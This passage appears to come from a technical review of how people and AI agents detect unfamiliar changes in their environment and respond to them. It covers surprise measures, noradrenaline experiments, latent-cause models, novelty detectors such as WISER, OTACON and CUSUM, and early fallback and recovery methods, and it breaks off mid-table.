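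An improbable observation is not always evidence of change. If an observation has a probability of one in a million whether or not anything has changed, its Shannon surprise is very high, but it does not favour either explanation, so W stays at H. The evidence for a change depends on the ratio of the observation's probability if the world has changed to its probability if it has not. Modirshanechi and colleagues list this ratio as "Bayes Factor surprise". They prove that in a world with sudden changes, it determines how much weight an ideal learner should give to its accumulated belief and how much to starting afresh. If changes happen on one step in ten, for example, an observation has to be 81 times as probable under a change to raise W from 0.1 to 0.9.

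This formula requires the probability of the observation if the world has changed. The missile task provides one, because the new average is always somewhere on the same line. For an unfamiliar event, an agent may have no good estimate of this probability, and W then depends heavily on what the agent's designers assumed.

People roughly follow the model. Jepma and colleagues analysed the predictions of 30 people. After an obvious change, in which the missile landed more than two standard deviations from the old average, their learning rate averaged 0.78, a little below the model's 0.87. After less obvious changes it averaged 0.48, well above the model's 0.26. One likely reason is that people expected too many changes. The hazard rates estimated from each person's predictions averaged about 0.3, almost four times the true rate.

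Modirshanechi and colleagues also note that, in the work of Nassar and colleagues, people predicting the next number do not seem to allow for the chance that the average is about to jump. They consider a change only after seeing a number that suggests one.

### Does noradrenaline signal that the world has changed?

Researchers cannot easily measure noradrenaline directly in a healthy person's brain, so they use drugs that alter its effects, and they measure pupil size and brain waves, which vary with activity in the locus coeruleus.

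Jepma and colleagues used both approaches. Each participant did the missile task twice, a week apart, once after taking 40 mg of atomoxetine and once after a placebo. Atomoxetine slows the removal of noradrenaline, so more of it remains available. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was given in each session. The researchers also recorded the P3, a brain wave that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a significant event, and had usable recordings from 27 people.

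A larger P3 predicted a higher learning rate, even when the prediction error was the same size. The P3 was also larger when the probability of a change or relative uncertainty was higher, which together set the learning rate in the model. But the drug had no overall effect on the P3 or the learning rate. It raised learning rates after changes in people whose rates were low on the placebo and lowered them in people whose rates were high.

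That pattern could arise by chance, because people with extreme scores on one day tend to score closer to the average on another. Jepma and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the drug and placebo labels 100,000 times. As strong a pattern appeared in 4 per cent of the shuffles for less obvious changes and 7 per cent for obvious ones, which is above the usual 5 per cent cutoff. A separate test of how widely people's learning rates varied supported a real effect in both cases. The evidence that the drug changed how people learned is therefore only suggestive.

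Lawson and colleagues tried the opposite manipulation. They gave 21 volunteers 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, and gave 19 others a placebo. In each of 336 trials, the volunteers heard a high or low tone, then saw a picture and indicated whether it showed a face or a house. The tones partly predicted the pictures, and this relationship changed without warning during the experiment. Visual noise blurred some of the pictures.

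People who took propranolol, which blocks noradrenaline, were slower to learn which tone went with which picture (p = 0.04), and they relied more on their expectations when the pictures were noisy. Drowsiness is an unlikely explanation, because the drug did not make people slower overall. The results fit the idea that noradrenaline gives more weight to new evidence. The theory also predicts that blocking noradrenaline reduces learning about volatility, meaning how quickly the pairings between tones and pictures were changing. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The study therefore supports a role for noradrenaline in learning more clearly than a specific role in detecting change.

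In the placebo group, volunteers' pupils widened when their estimate of volatility was high or when the relationship between tones and pictures differed from what they had learned. Propranolol weakened both effects, although average pupil size was the same in the two groups.

In both of these studies, the changes were relevant to the participants' task, although Lawson and colleagues did not tell their volunteers that the tones predicted the pictures. Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, tested whether the pupil responds to changes that people have no reason to follow. They played tones at 20 per second, too fast for listeners to track one by one. Some sequences changed from a repeating ten-tone pattern to random tones, and others changed from random tones to a repeating pattern. The listeners' task was to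 detect short silent gaps unrelated to the patterns.

The listeners' pupils widened when a pattern broke down, and the difference from an unbroken pattern became clear after 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. Their pupils did not widen when a pattern emerged. The researchers found this with 18 people and again with 14 others. People can hear both kinds of change equally well when asked to, and earlier brain recordings had shown responses to both. In Zhao and colleagues' explanation, a single wrong tone contradicts the listener's model of a repeating pattern, but evidence of a new pattern has to build up gradually because a random sequence could contain any tone.

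Further experiments tested this explanation. Pupils still widened when the broken pattern continued with the same ten tones in random order, so the response did not require an unfamiliar tone. Pupils also widened when a random sequence turned into a single repeated tone, but much less when it turned into two alternating tones, and not at all when it turned into a pattern of five or ten tones. When the researchers asked another group of 14 people to listen for the pattern changes, pupils widened for both kinds of change. Whether a change causes an interruption therefore seems to depend on a person's task as well as on the input.

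Such selectivity is sensible because, as Zhao and colleagues note, building detailed models of irrelevant signals takes a lot of resources, and too many interruptions would disrupt whatever the brain is doing. The drawback is that people may not automatically notice a change that doesn't contradict any of their beliefs.

None of these measures can establish that noradrenaline is the brain's change signal. Pupil size follows activity in the locus coeruleus, but researchers do not fully understand the connection, and mental effort also widens the pupils. The P3 also responds to drugs that act on acetylcholine. Atomoxetine increases both dopamine and noradrenaline in the cortex, and Jepma and colleagues could not tell whether it affected short bursts of these chemicals or their background level. Propranolol lowered heart rate and blood pressure, so it might have affected learning partly through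 the body. Lawson and colleagues cite a study in which a drug that blocks a different family of noradrenaline receptors moderately increased people's estimates of volatility, so the idea that more noradrenaline means faster learning is probably too simple.

An engineer can build a machine that calculates W and T without knowing which chemicals carry them in the brain.

### Recalling an old context or creating a new one

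After each observation, the change-point model can only adjust its belief or start again, so it has to relearn an old situation when it returns. A driver who has learned to handle ice should not have to learn it again every winter, or forget how to drive on dry roads in the meantime. In latent-cause inference, the learner instead assumes that observations come from hidden causes, or contexts, and keeps a separate memory for each one. After each observation, it infers whether the current context continues, an old one has returned, or a new one has begun.

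The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

p(context given observation) ∝ p(observation in that context) × p(context)

Many models give each known context a prior probability proportional to how often it has occurred, and reserve a small share of the probability for a new context. Suppose a driver has driven 80 times on dry roads and 10 times on ice, and the share for a new context equals another 10 drives. The table uses made-up probabilities to show what the driver should infer from two observations.

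| Context | Prior | Probability of a long skid | Belief after a long skid | Probability of a steady pull to one side | Belief after a steady pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.001 | 14% |
| Ice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 78% | 0.001 | 2% |
| New context | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19% | 0.05 | 85% |

After a long skid, a driver should recall what worked on ice. If the car instead pulls steadily to one side, that fits neither the driver's memory of dry roads nor that of ice, so the driver should form a new memory for this situation, whose cause might turn out to be a flat tyre. Both events are very surprising on a dry road, so the driver could not choose between these responses based on surprise alone.

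*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) used this idea to explain why fears return. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone gradually stops freezing if the tone is repeated many times without a shock. But the fear often comes back after a delay, or when the rat returns to the place where it learned to fear the tone, which shows that the original memory was not overwritten. According to the latent-cause explanation, the rat kept that memory because it inferred from the sudden absence of shocks that it was in a new context.

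If this is right, a gradual change should instead lead the rat to modify its original memory, because each small step would look like the old context with a little noise. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual Extinction Prevents the Return of Fear* by making the shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them at once. Fear returned less in these rats than in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. The same mechanism could cause trouble elsewhere, because a learner may overwrite useful knowledge during a slow change without noticing the change.

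Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) extended the approach to human movement in *Contextual Inference Underlies the Learning of Sensorimotor Repertoires*. In the experiments, people moved a handle while a robot pushed their hand sideways, and they learned to push back. The paper's model, COIN (short for contextual inference), keeps a memory for each pattern of forces and estimates how probable each context is at every moment. These probabilities determine how much each memory contributes to the next movement and how much the latest error changes that memory.

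In one experiment, people experienced a force in one direction for a long period, then a force in the opposite direction for a short period, until they seemed to have lost what they first learned. Only two more trials with the original force brought much of the first adaptation back. In the COIN model, those trials mainly provide evidence that the old context has returned, and people still have their memory for it, so they don't have to learn the skill again. Someone who seems to learn very quickly may therefore be remembering something they learned earlier.

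COIN's success in predicting behaviour does not prove that the brain performs these calculations. The sideways push in the experiments was also a mild kind of unfamiliar event, because people could feel it from the first trial and already knew how to resist a push. Latent-cause models can infer that a new context has begun, but they represent it using features the learner already has. A lane-following car with no feature for snow could use such a model to open a new memory when its lane estimates became erratic, but the memory would contain only those estimates.

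## How can an agent detect an unfamiliar event, and how quickly?

To detect an unfamiliar event, an agent needs a number that rises when something is wrong and a threshold for raising an alarm. Engineers have built that number from unusual inputs, disagreement among models, a world model's failed predictions, and violated expectations in a plan. Each signal misses some events that another would catch. The threshold determines how long the agent waits and how often it is wrong.

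### Unusual inputs

The simplest signal measures how different the current input is from the training data. There are several ways to do this:

- **Density:** the designers fit a probability distribution to the training inputs, and the agent flags any input that the distribution makes very improbable.
- **Distance:** a network turns each input into a list of features, and the agent flags an input whose features are far from those of every known class. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) lists this among the standard approaches.
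- **Reconstruction error:** a network learns to compress training inputs and rebuild them. It has had no practice with unfamiliar inputs, so it tends to rebuild them badly.

The lane-following car that has never encountered snow could use any of these methods. An image of a white road might be improbable, far from all the roads in its training data, and hard to reconstruct.

In *Cognitive Agentic AI*, Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues used similarity to detect unfamiliar activities on a humanoid robot that comments on what people are doing. One AI model describes the robot's camera images in words, and another reduces each description to keywords. The robot compares these with the keywords stored for 14 familiar activities. If the similarity is above 90 per cent, the robot uses its existing policy. Between 60 and 89 per cent, it treats the activity as new but adapts what it knows about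 the most similar familiar one. The researchers left how to handle activities below 60 per cent for future work.

The robot's reported accuracy in detecting new activities is 89 per cent, but some of its stored keywords have little to do with the activity. For drinking, "stairs" was the third most common keyword, after "drinking" and "coffee", so the robot might mistake a familiar activity in a different room for a new one.

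Unfamiliar objects are often harder to find than in a typical test, where one object fills the picture. For *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) collected images from an agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. They added a type of object absent from the normal game, such as a jukebox, to some episodes. The new content filled at least 1 per cent of the picture in only 3,530 of the 20,988 test images from these episodes. An agent in a changed world may therefore receive mostly images that show little or nothing new.

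Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed case gets a higher score than a normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but an agent has to use one. Feeney and colleagues found that the detectors with the best AUC could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most.

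A detector that checks each input separately will miss familiar things in the wrong order or place, such as the swapped pictures in the maze experiment. It will also miss many changes in the effects of the agent's actions. For example, when the push in CartPole gets weaker, each reading of the cart and pole can still be ordinary.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting settings. The models usually agree about situations that were common in training, because the data pushed them all towards the same answer, but they may disagree about situations that were rare or absent.

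Suppose five models predict a car's stopping distance. Their predictions might range from 24 to 26 metres on an ordinary road, but from 20 to 70 metres on a surface missing from the training data. The agent can calculate this spread before it brakes, whereas any signal that depends on the outcome is available only afterwards.

But the models can agree and all be wrong. If the push in CartPole gets weaker after training, five models that learned the old push will make the same mistaken prediction. Disagreement mainly reveals situations missing from the training data, and a weaker push does not take the agent into one of those. To detect the change, the agent has to compare the models' predictions with what happens next.

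RIQN, a detector that Danesh and Fern published in 2021, makes this comparison. An ensemble of five models predicts each feature of the next observation, and RIQN measures how far the predictions are from the real value rather than how much the models disagree. It does this separately for every feature, which becomes slow when there are many.

### A world model's failed predictions

An agent that already has a world model can use its predictions to detect changes. One widely used family of world models, called Dreamer, keeps a compressed memory of what has happened so far. Before each observation, it uses this memory to assign probabilities to possible states of the world. After the observation, it calculates the probabilities again. The difference is the agent's surprise:

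surprise = Σ after(z) × log [after(z) / before(z)]

Here z ranges over the possible states. This is a form of Bayesian surprise, but with "before" and "after" in the opposite order from the earlier formula for people.

Suppose there are only two states, and the model gives a clear road a probability of 95 per cent and a blocked road 5 per cent. If the next image changes these to 97 and 3 per cent, the surprise is about 0.005, using natural logarithms. If it changes them to 10 and 90 per cent, the surprise is about 2.4.

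The designers would normally have to choose how much surprise should trigger an alarm, which is difficult without knowing what changes to expect. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, found a way to avoid choosing a threshold. Their detector compares the model's full belief, based on both its memory and the current image, with three poorer guesses:

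- A is the divergence between the full belief and a guess from memory alone. This is the surprise defined above.
- B is the divergence between the full belief and a guess with neither memory nor image.
- C is the divergence between the full belief and a guess from the image alone.

The detector raises an alarm when A > B − C. In a familiar world, memory predicts the present well, so A is small. The image alone is also informative, so C is much smaller than B. After a change, A tends to rise and B − C tends to fall. With made-up numbers, A might rise from 0.5 to 7 while B − C falls from 5 to 2.

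The researchers tested this method on video games and simulated robots, with 300 episodes for each kind of change. When nothing had changed, the method's false positive rate was at most 1 per cent, compared with between 5 and 68 per cent for RIQN. It detected invisible cars in the game Freeway almost immediately. On average, it took 53 steps to detect that a boxer could use only one arm and 113 steps to detect increased damping in a four-legged robot. Its AUC for the robot was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

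RIQN was sometimes much faster. When damping increased in a version of CartPole, RIQN raised an alarm after 1.7 steps and the new method after 25. But RIQN also had its highest rate of false positives in CartPole. A detector that raises frequent false alarms will seem quick, because one of them will soon follow any change.

A detector that uses a world model can also raise false alarms about things that have not changed. In one test, researchers disabled the goal in a small maze, but the detector often reacted to the view through a door, which the agent had rarely seen during training. Its accuracy was 49 per cent, and it rose to 91 per cent after the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the door.

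### WISER: using surprise to decide which sensors to trust

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used surprise to identify faulty observations before they could mislead the agent. Their method, WISER, works as follows when the agent has several sensors:

1. The world model processes each sensor's data separately, with the other sensors blanked out, and calculates the surprise.
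2. WISER ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It removes the most surprising sensor, then the next, and recalculates the surprise each time.
4. The agent acts on whichever version gave the least surprise.

With seven sensors, the shortcut takes about 14 calculations, while a full search of every combination would take 128. The shortcut usually performed about as well as the full search. A missing sensor would normally count as surprising too, so the researchers blanked out random sensors during training so that the training data included missing readings.

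Researchers tested WISER in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors failing at once. The failures included glare, random noise and delayed images. The agent with WISER generally kept the highest scores as failures accumulated, while the ordinary agent's scores often fell to zero or below. Delayed images made every agent perform worse. At least one sensor always worked, so these tests do not cover a failure of all the sensors at once.

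When an agent's only sensor is a single camera, WISER rates each image. It accepts clean images, cleans up slightly noisy ones, and rejects badly corrupted ones. After a rejection, the agent acts on the state its world model predicts. These predictions gradually drift from reality, so WISER realigns the agent's memory when it next accepts an image.

The main single-camera version measures reconstruction error instead of Bayesian surprise. It rejects an image when the error is five standard deviations from its normal average. The researchers also tried using Bayesian surprise for this decision and compared it with a network they trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise (random variation in each pixel). The table shows average driving scores when 75 per cent of the images were corrupted.

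| Corruption | Network trained on Gaussian noise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |
| Jitter in brightness or contrast | −466 | 72 |

The trained network did better on the noise it had learned and on blocked images, but it failed badly on the other three types. Surprise scored lower than the network on those first two, but its average score was positive for every type. This is a good reason to use surprise when nobody knows what will go wrong. The scores varied widely between runs, though, with standard deviations for surprise of 131 to 333.

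Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the rejection method to Cosmos, a very different kind of world model that generates video. They corrupted 75 per cent of the input frames in a video of a robot arm pouring a drink. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810, a relative improvement of about 7 per cent. The method can therefore work with such a model, but the test measured the quality of one video scene, not an agent's decisions.

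The experiments measured driving scores, safety costs and video quality, but not detection delay or false alarms. WISER also treats surprise mainly as a sign of bad data. A real pedestrian on a road the model expected to be empty may be very surprising, and ignoring that image would be dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that an agent cannot know for certain which parts of an observation are noise. The project page for *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes noisy observations as only a "focused subset" of the wider problem. The researchers briefly tested changes in meaning, such as cows that attack like zombies in a simple game, and claimed only that the results showed some potential.

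### Violated expectations in a plan

A symbolic plan specifies what must be true before each action and what should be true afterwards. After acting, the agent checks whether the expected effects have occurred.

The pogo-stick task in NovelCraft takes about 60 actions, and the agent has to cut wood, make a tap, place it next to a tree and collect rubber. If a change to the game stops some trees from producing rubber, an agent that uses the tap and finds none can tell which expectation failed. This gives it a better starting point for diagnosis than a high surprise score for a whole image. The change is also likely to matter, because the agent needs the rubber.

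The drawback is that the agent finds out only when it reaches that step, after it has made the tap. It may also miss dangers that are not part of its plan, such as explosives appearing beside the path, because they do not cause any expected effect to fail. A plan also cannot include expectations about things the agent has no symbols for.

Feeney and colleagues found evidence that detectors using both images and the game's symbolic description could detect changes sooner than detectors using only one of them. But even a failed action may not mean the world has changed, because real actions sometimes fail by chance, so the agent still has to decide how much evidence it needs before concluding that something has changed.

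### How long should an agent wait before raising an alarm?

An agent that raises an alarm after one odd observation will be fast but often wrong. One that waits for more evidence will be slower and more reliable. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which Page published in 1954, makes this trade-off precise. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives it in this form:

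evidence = log [p(observation if changed) / p(observation if unchanged)]

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence)

The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. The ratio inside the logarithm also determines how much an ideal learner should doubt its old beliefs.

Before a change, the evidence is negative on average, because the observations fit the old distribution better. After the change, it is positive on average, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains. Resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents a long normal period from building up a large negative total, which later evidence would have to offset before the agent could detect the change.

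Two formulas describe the rule's performance, and *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives both in equivalent form:

detection delay ≈ h / D

mean time to a false alarm ≥ e<sup>h</sup>

Both times are measured in observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which equals the average evidence each observation adds after the change. The total therefore takes about h / D observations to reach h. No other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits work on this result to Moustakides.

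For example, suppose a sensor's readings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a change raises the average to 1. The evidence from a reading x is then x − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.1 give evidence of −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6. The total starts at zero and cannot go below it, so it becomes 0, 0.9, 1.3 and then 0.7.

For a shift of m standard deviations, D = m² / 2, so D is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 4.5 for a shift of three. With h = 9.2, the delays are about 9.2 / 0.5 = 18 observations and 9.2 / 4.5 = 2 observations. At ten observations a second, that is about 1.8 seconds and 0.2 seconds.

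This threshold guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least e<sup>9.2</sup>, or about 9,900 observations. At ten observations a second, that is only 16.5 minutes. The next table shows how much guaranteeing longer periods would slow detection.

| Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm | h | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 minutes | 9.2 | 1.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
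| 1 day | 13.7 | 2.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 year | 19.6 | 3.9 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

As h increases, false alarms become exponentially rarer, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. An agent can therefore make false alarms tens of thousands of times rarer by waiting about twice as long. The extra wait is very short for a large change, but for a small one it is two seconds, which may be too long.

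The formulas also give the smallest change an agent can detect in time. If it must raise an alarm within half a second, it has five observations. With h = 9.2, D must then be at least 1.84, which means a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations. The agent would probably detect smaller shifts too late.

These figures are approximations. The delay formula is most accurate for high thresholds, and when the calculated delay is only two observations, the real average could easily be longer. The calculation also assumes that each observation provides independent evidence. Camera images a tenth of a second apart are often nearly identical, so taking more of them will not speed up detection as much as the formula predicts.

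A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the agent knows the new distribution, which it doesn't when the event is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent expects the average to rise by 1, but it falls by 1 instead. The evidence then averages −1.5, the total stays near zero, and the agent may not raise an alarm for a very long time. If the average rises by only 0.5, the evidence averages zero, so the total has no upward trend.

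Statisticians have partial solutions. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* mentions generalised likelihood ratio tests, which use whichever candidate distribution best fits the recent data, and mixture tests, which average over the candidates. Both help if the designers know roughly what kind of change to expect, because the designers have to supply the candidates.

### OTACON: detecting a change without knowing what comes next

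*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes OTACON, a system that needs only a model of the world before a change. It works alongside an activity recogniser, a program that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to identify what someone is doing at home, such as cooking or sleeping. OTACON builds a probability model from the recogniser's training data and calculates the surprisal (another name for Shannon surprise) of each new observation under that model. A second program looks for a change in the pattern of surprisals and estimates when it began. OTACON can then discard older data and retrain the recogniser on data from after the change.

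The Gaussian example shows why this can work. The surprisal of a reading x is x² / 2 plus a constant. If the average reading shifts by one standard deviation in either direction, the average surprisal rises by 0.5, and if it shifts by three, the average surprisal rises by 4.5. These increases equal the values of D in the CUSUM example, but here the agent does not need to know the new average reading.

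However, surprisal is a noisier signal than the evidence in CUSUM. In this example, a shift of one standard deviation raises the average surprisal by only 0.7 of its own usual standard deviation, but raises the average evidence in CUSUM by 1.0 of its own. Surprisal can also fall after a change. A broken sensor that always reports its old average will produce unusually low surprisal, so the agent should watch for both rises and falls.

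Holder and colleagues tested OTACON with data based on four real homes. Each trial simulated 200 days, with a change at a random point between days 30 and 50. They ran 90 trials for each of eight kinds of change. They did not tell OTACON's developers about the changes until afterwards. They counted a detection as correct only if it came after the change and there had been no earlier false alarm. The delays are averages over the trials in which OTACON detected the change.

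| Change | Correct detections | Average delay in days | Trials with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 0.9 | 9% |
| A different inhabitant | 90% | 6.5 | 2% |
| Routine from a later period | 94% | 13.5 | 3% |
| Pretended departures from home | 87% | 18.7 | 0% |
| Cold weather triggering motion sensors | 57% | 36.5 | 11% |
| Activities speeded up | 22% | 48.2 | 0% |
| Sensors off in one room | 17% | 95.2 | 1% |
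| Extra sensors switched on | 17% | 103.0 | 0% |

OTACON, a program that recognises activities in a home, detected visitors within a day but often took weeks to detect other changes. A car has only seconds, although it also receives observations much more often than a home does. Three of those changes had little effect on how well OTACON recognised activities, so detecting them slowly did little harm.

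The researchers compared OTACON with two standard detectors. The first monitors the program's error rate, which varied so much on normal days that the detector raised false alarms in at least 76 per cent of trials for every kind of change, even after they adjusted its settings. The second examines each feature separately and had false alarm rates of between 9 and 88 per cent. It did better than OTACON in cold weather, with 90 per cent correct detections and a shorter delay, but OTACON was more reliable overall. OTACON probably benefited from considering all the features together, because a combination can be unusual even if each part is normal.

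### Changes that are too slow or too dangerous to detect in time

Most of these tests used sudden changes, but real sensors often deteriorate gradually, for example when a camera lens fogs up. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether agents could detect gradual deterioration from a world model's prediction errors. He trained four simulated robots to move, then gradually distorted their velocity readings.

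Three kinds of detector had a sharp threshold for the rate of drift. Below it, they treated the errors as normal variation, but slightly above it they almost always raised an alarm. A larger world model predicted more accurately but did not help detect slower drift, because the detector compared each error with the model's normal variation, which also became smaller.

No detector picked up drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Hong attributes this to positive and negative distortions cancelling out, which is not fully convincing because his measure squares the errors, making them all positive. The cyclical distortion also never exceeded 0.5, even at its strongest setting, while a steady drift of only 0.001 per step would reach 0.7 by the end of an episode. The result suggests that one type of test may miss cyclical changes, but it doesn't prove that they are undetectable.

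The problem was more serious for a one-legged hopping robot. At one rate of drift, it fell after an average of 25 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was unstable even with almost no drift, falling in about half of those episodes, so drift did not cause every fall. Still, a detection delay is acceptable only if it is shorter than the time the agent has before it fails. A fragile agent may need to become more stable before a better detector can help it.

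### Unusual events that do not matter

A common objection to these detectors is that many unusual events are harmless. In NovelCraft, 51 of the 53 additions neither helped nor hindered the agent. If the agent stopped for every harmless addition, such as a jukebox, it would take longer to build a pogo stick and be no safer. In a car, needless braking can cause an accident, which was one reason Uber gave for delaying its emergency response.

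OTACON separates detection from adaptation. It can detect any change in surprisal but retrains the activity recogniser only if performance has fallen. It also monitors the recogniser's outputs, which may reveal problems that the raw sensor data does not.

This requires a way to measure performance. The test environment gave OTACON a running accuracy score, but in a real home somebody would have to know what the inhabitant was actually doing. A drop in performance can also come too late to be a useful warning. For a self-driving car, the first clear drop may be a crash. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that an agent in a dangerous environment may be unable to recover by the time its rewards decline.

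An agent could combine the two approaches by taking a small precaution at an early signal, such as surprise, and changing what it has learned when it measures a fall in performance. It could also check whether the unusual input changes its predicted outcome or preferred action. If it would do the same thing either way, the alarm is probably less urgent. However, this check depends on the agent's predictions, which may be wrong in a changed world.

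### Are detectors recognising novelty or missing what is familiar?

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis. They argued that many image-based detectors flag an unfamiliar object because it lacks features learned from familiar objects, not because the detectors recognise anything new about it.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how such detectors calculate a familiarity score for each image, often the highest probability that the classifier gives to any known class. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise cars, bicycles and pedestrians. A clear picture of a car might produce raw scores of 6, 1 and 1, which become probabilities of 99, 0.7 and 0.7 per cent. An unfamiliar animal might produce raw scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which become 45, 27 and 27 per cent. The low maximum would trigger an alarm.

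But if the animal is standing next to a car, the classifier may still give "car" 99 per cent because the car's features are there, and the detector will then miss the animal. The detector may also raise an alarm when nothing is new, for example if a sign hides most of a car's familiar features.

Sometimes the absence of familiar features is what an agent needs to detect. For example, a lane-following car should slow down when it can no longer find the lane, whether or not it has a concept of snow. An agent that relies on this absence is most likely to miss an unfamiliar event in a busy scene, where something familiar is nearly always present.

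An agent can examine each part of an image separately, so that it does not miss an unfamiliar animal because the image also contains a familiar car. A world model may also help, because it predicts the whole scene and an unexpected animal should increase its prediction error. But Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that the part of an image with the largest error is not always the part that has changed. Neither method guarantees that the agent will represent the animal as something new.

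### Why no detector can catch every change

Unless a detector raises an alarm all the time, it must accept some sequences of observations as normal. It will miss any change that produces only those sequences.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a sensor starts reporting every value as positive, so that a reading of −1.2 becomes 1.2. Surprisal depends only on x², so its distribution does not change. An agent that monitors only surprisal will never detect the change, but one that counts negative readings will detect it quickly. If a change does not affect the observations at all, as when sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock, no way of processing them will reveal it.

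Zollicoffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that learning to detect everything outside the training data may be impossible in some situations. Detection is still useful, and designers can focus on changes that would cause harm, add sensors where different dangers look the same, and combine detectors that miss different things.

Combining detectors produces more false alarms, and raising their thresholds to compensate slows detection. The CUSUM formulas give estimates of both effects. If an agent runs four independent detectors, each with a false alarm about every 9,900 observations, together they will raise one about every 2,500. To return to the original rate, the designers would have to raise each threshold from 9.2 to about 10.6. For a shift of one standard deviation, this adds about three observations to the delay, or 0.3 seconds at ten observations a second.

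## What can an agent do in the first seconds?

After an alarm, an agent usually has to act before it knows what has gone wrong. It can stop, go back to something familiar, improvise, work out a new plan or ask a person. Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good response:

1. Survive. Some failures destroy the agent or hurt someone, so it cannot learn by failing repeatedly.
2. Cope with irreversible effects. The agent cannot recover spent fuel or lost time, and it may be unable to undo physical damage.
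3. Handle long tasks with several goals. The goals may conflict, run on different timescales, or be as hard to specify as obeying the law.
4. Cope with partial observation, because sensors show only part of the situation.
5. Adapt to an open world by learning new strategies and changing old ones.
6. Act at the speed the situation demands, which means reacting quickly when necessary and thinking for longer when possible.
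7. Carry on without a rehearsal. The agent should pursue its mission even during its first encounter with an event.
8. Improve after only a few exposures.

Some of an agent's aims in the first seconds conflict. A delivery drone that lands at the first sign of trouble is more likely to survive, but it does not deliver its parcel. Looking around helps when the agent can observe only part of its situation, but it takes time. An agent usually needs some experience of an event to get better at handling it, but one irreversible mistake may end its chances to learn.

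### Fixed fallbacks and replanning

A fallback, such as a drone returning to base, is fast because its designers decide in advance what triggers it and what it does. Wray and colleagues object that the mission is abandoned and the agent learns nothing. Because a fallback is designed in advance, it also depends on assumptions that the event may have made false. Cruise's car, for example, made things worse when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

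The agent must also choose a fallback while it is still possible. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the agent spends two seconds deciding before it brakes, the car needs 80 metres.

An agent can instead search for a new plan that still reaches its goal. Some robots do this with a time limit and use a fallback if the search fails. Wray and colleagues think this comes close to meeting the requirements, but they point out that a limit set in advance may not suit the situation. For example, a two-second limit is too long for a car one second from a collision, while a parked robot could safely search for longer.

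An agent that starts planning only after it detects danger can also be too late. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), a simulated drone that did this reached the intended safe area in only 15 per cent of trials.

### Steering back to familiar states

An agent in an unfamiliar situation might try to return to one it can handle. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in *You Only Live Once*, using a setting they call single-life reinforcement learning. The agent has experience from a related environment and gets one long trial in a changed one, without resets or help. It has to complete the task only once.

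In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value of each state, meaning the future reward it can expect from there, but these estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar states. If the agent overestimates their value, it may wander among them indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, adds a reward for reaching states like the best ones in the agent's past. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish past states from those in the current trial, and the agent receives:

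new reward = task reward − log(1 − p)

Here p is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the current state came from the past data. With natural logarithms, a state with a p of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the reward, and one with a p of 0.1 adds 0.1. The discriminator's training gives more weight to past states with high values, so the agent is rewarded for making progress on the task as well as for reaching familiar states.

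The researchers ran ten trials for each of four changes and compared QWALE with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues reinforcement learning from what the agent already knows. They capped each trial at 200,000 steps and recorded a failed trial as taking 200,000 steps.

| Change | QWALE: successes | QWALE: average steps | QWALE: median steps | Fine-tuning: successes | Fine-tuning: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
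| Mug starts in a new place | 9 | 44,400 | 8,900 | 7 | 123,700 |
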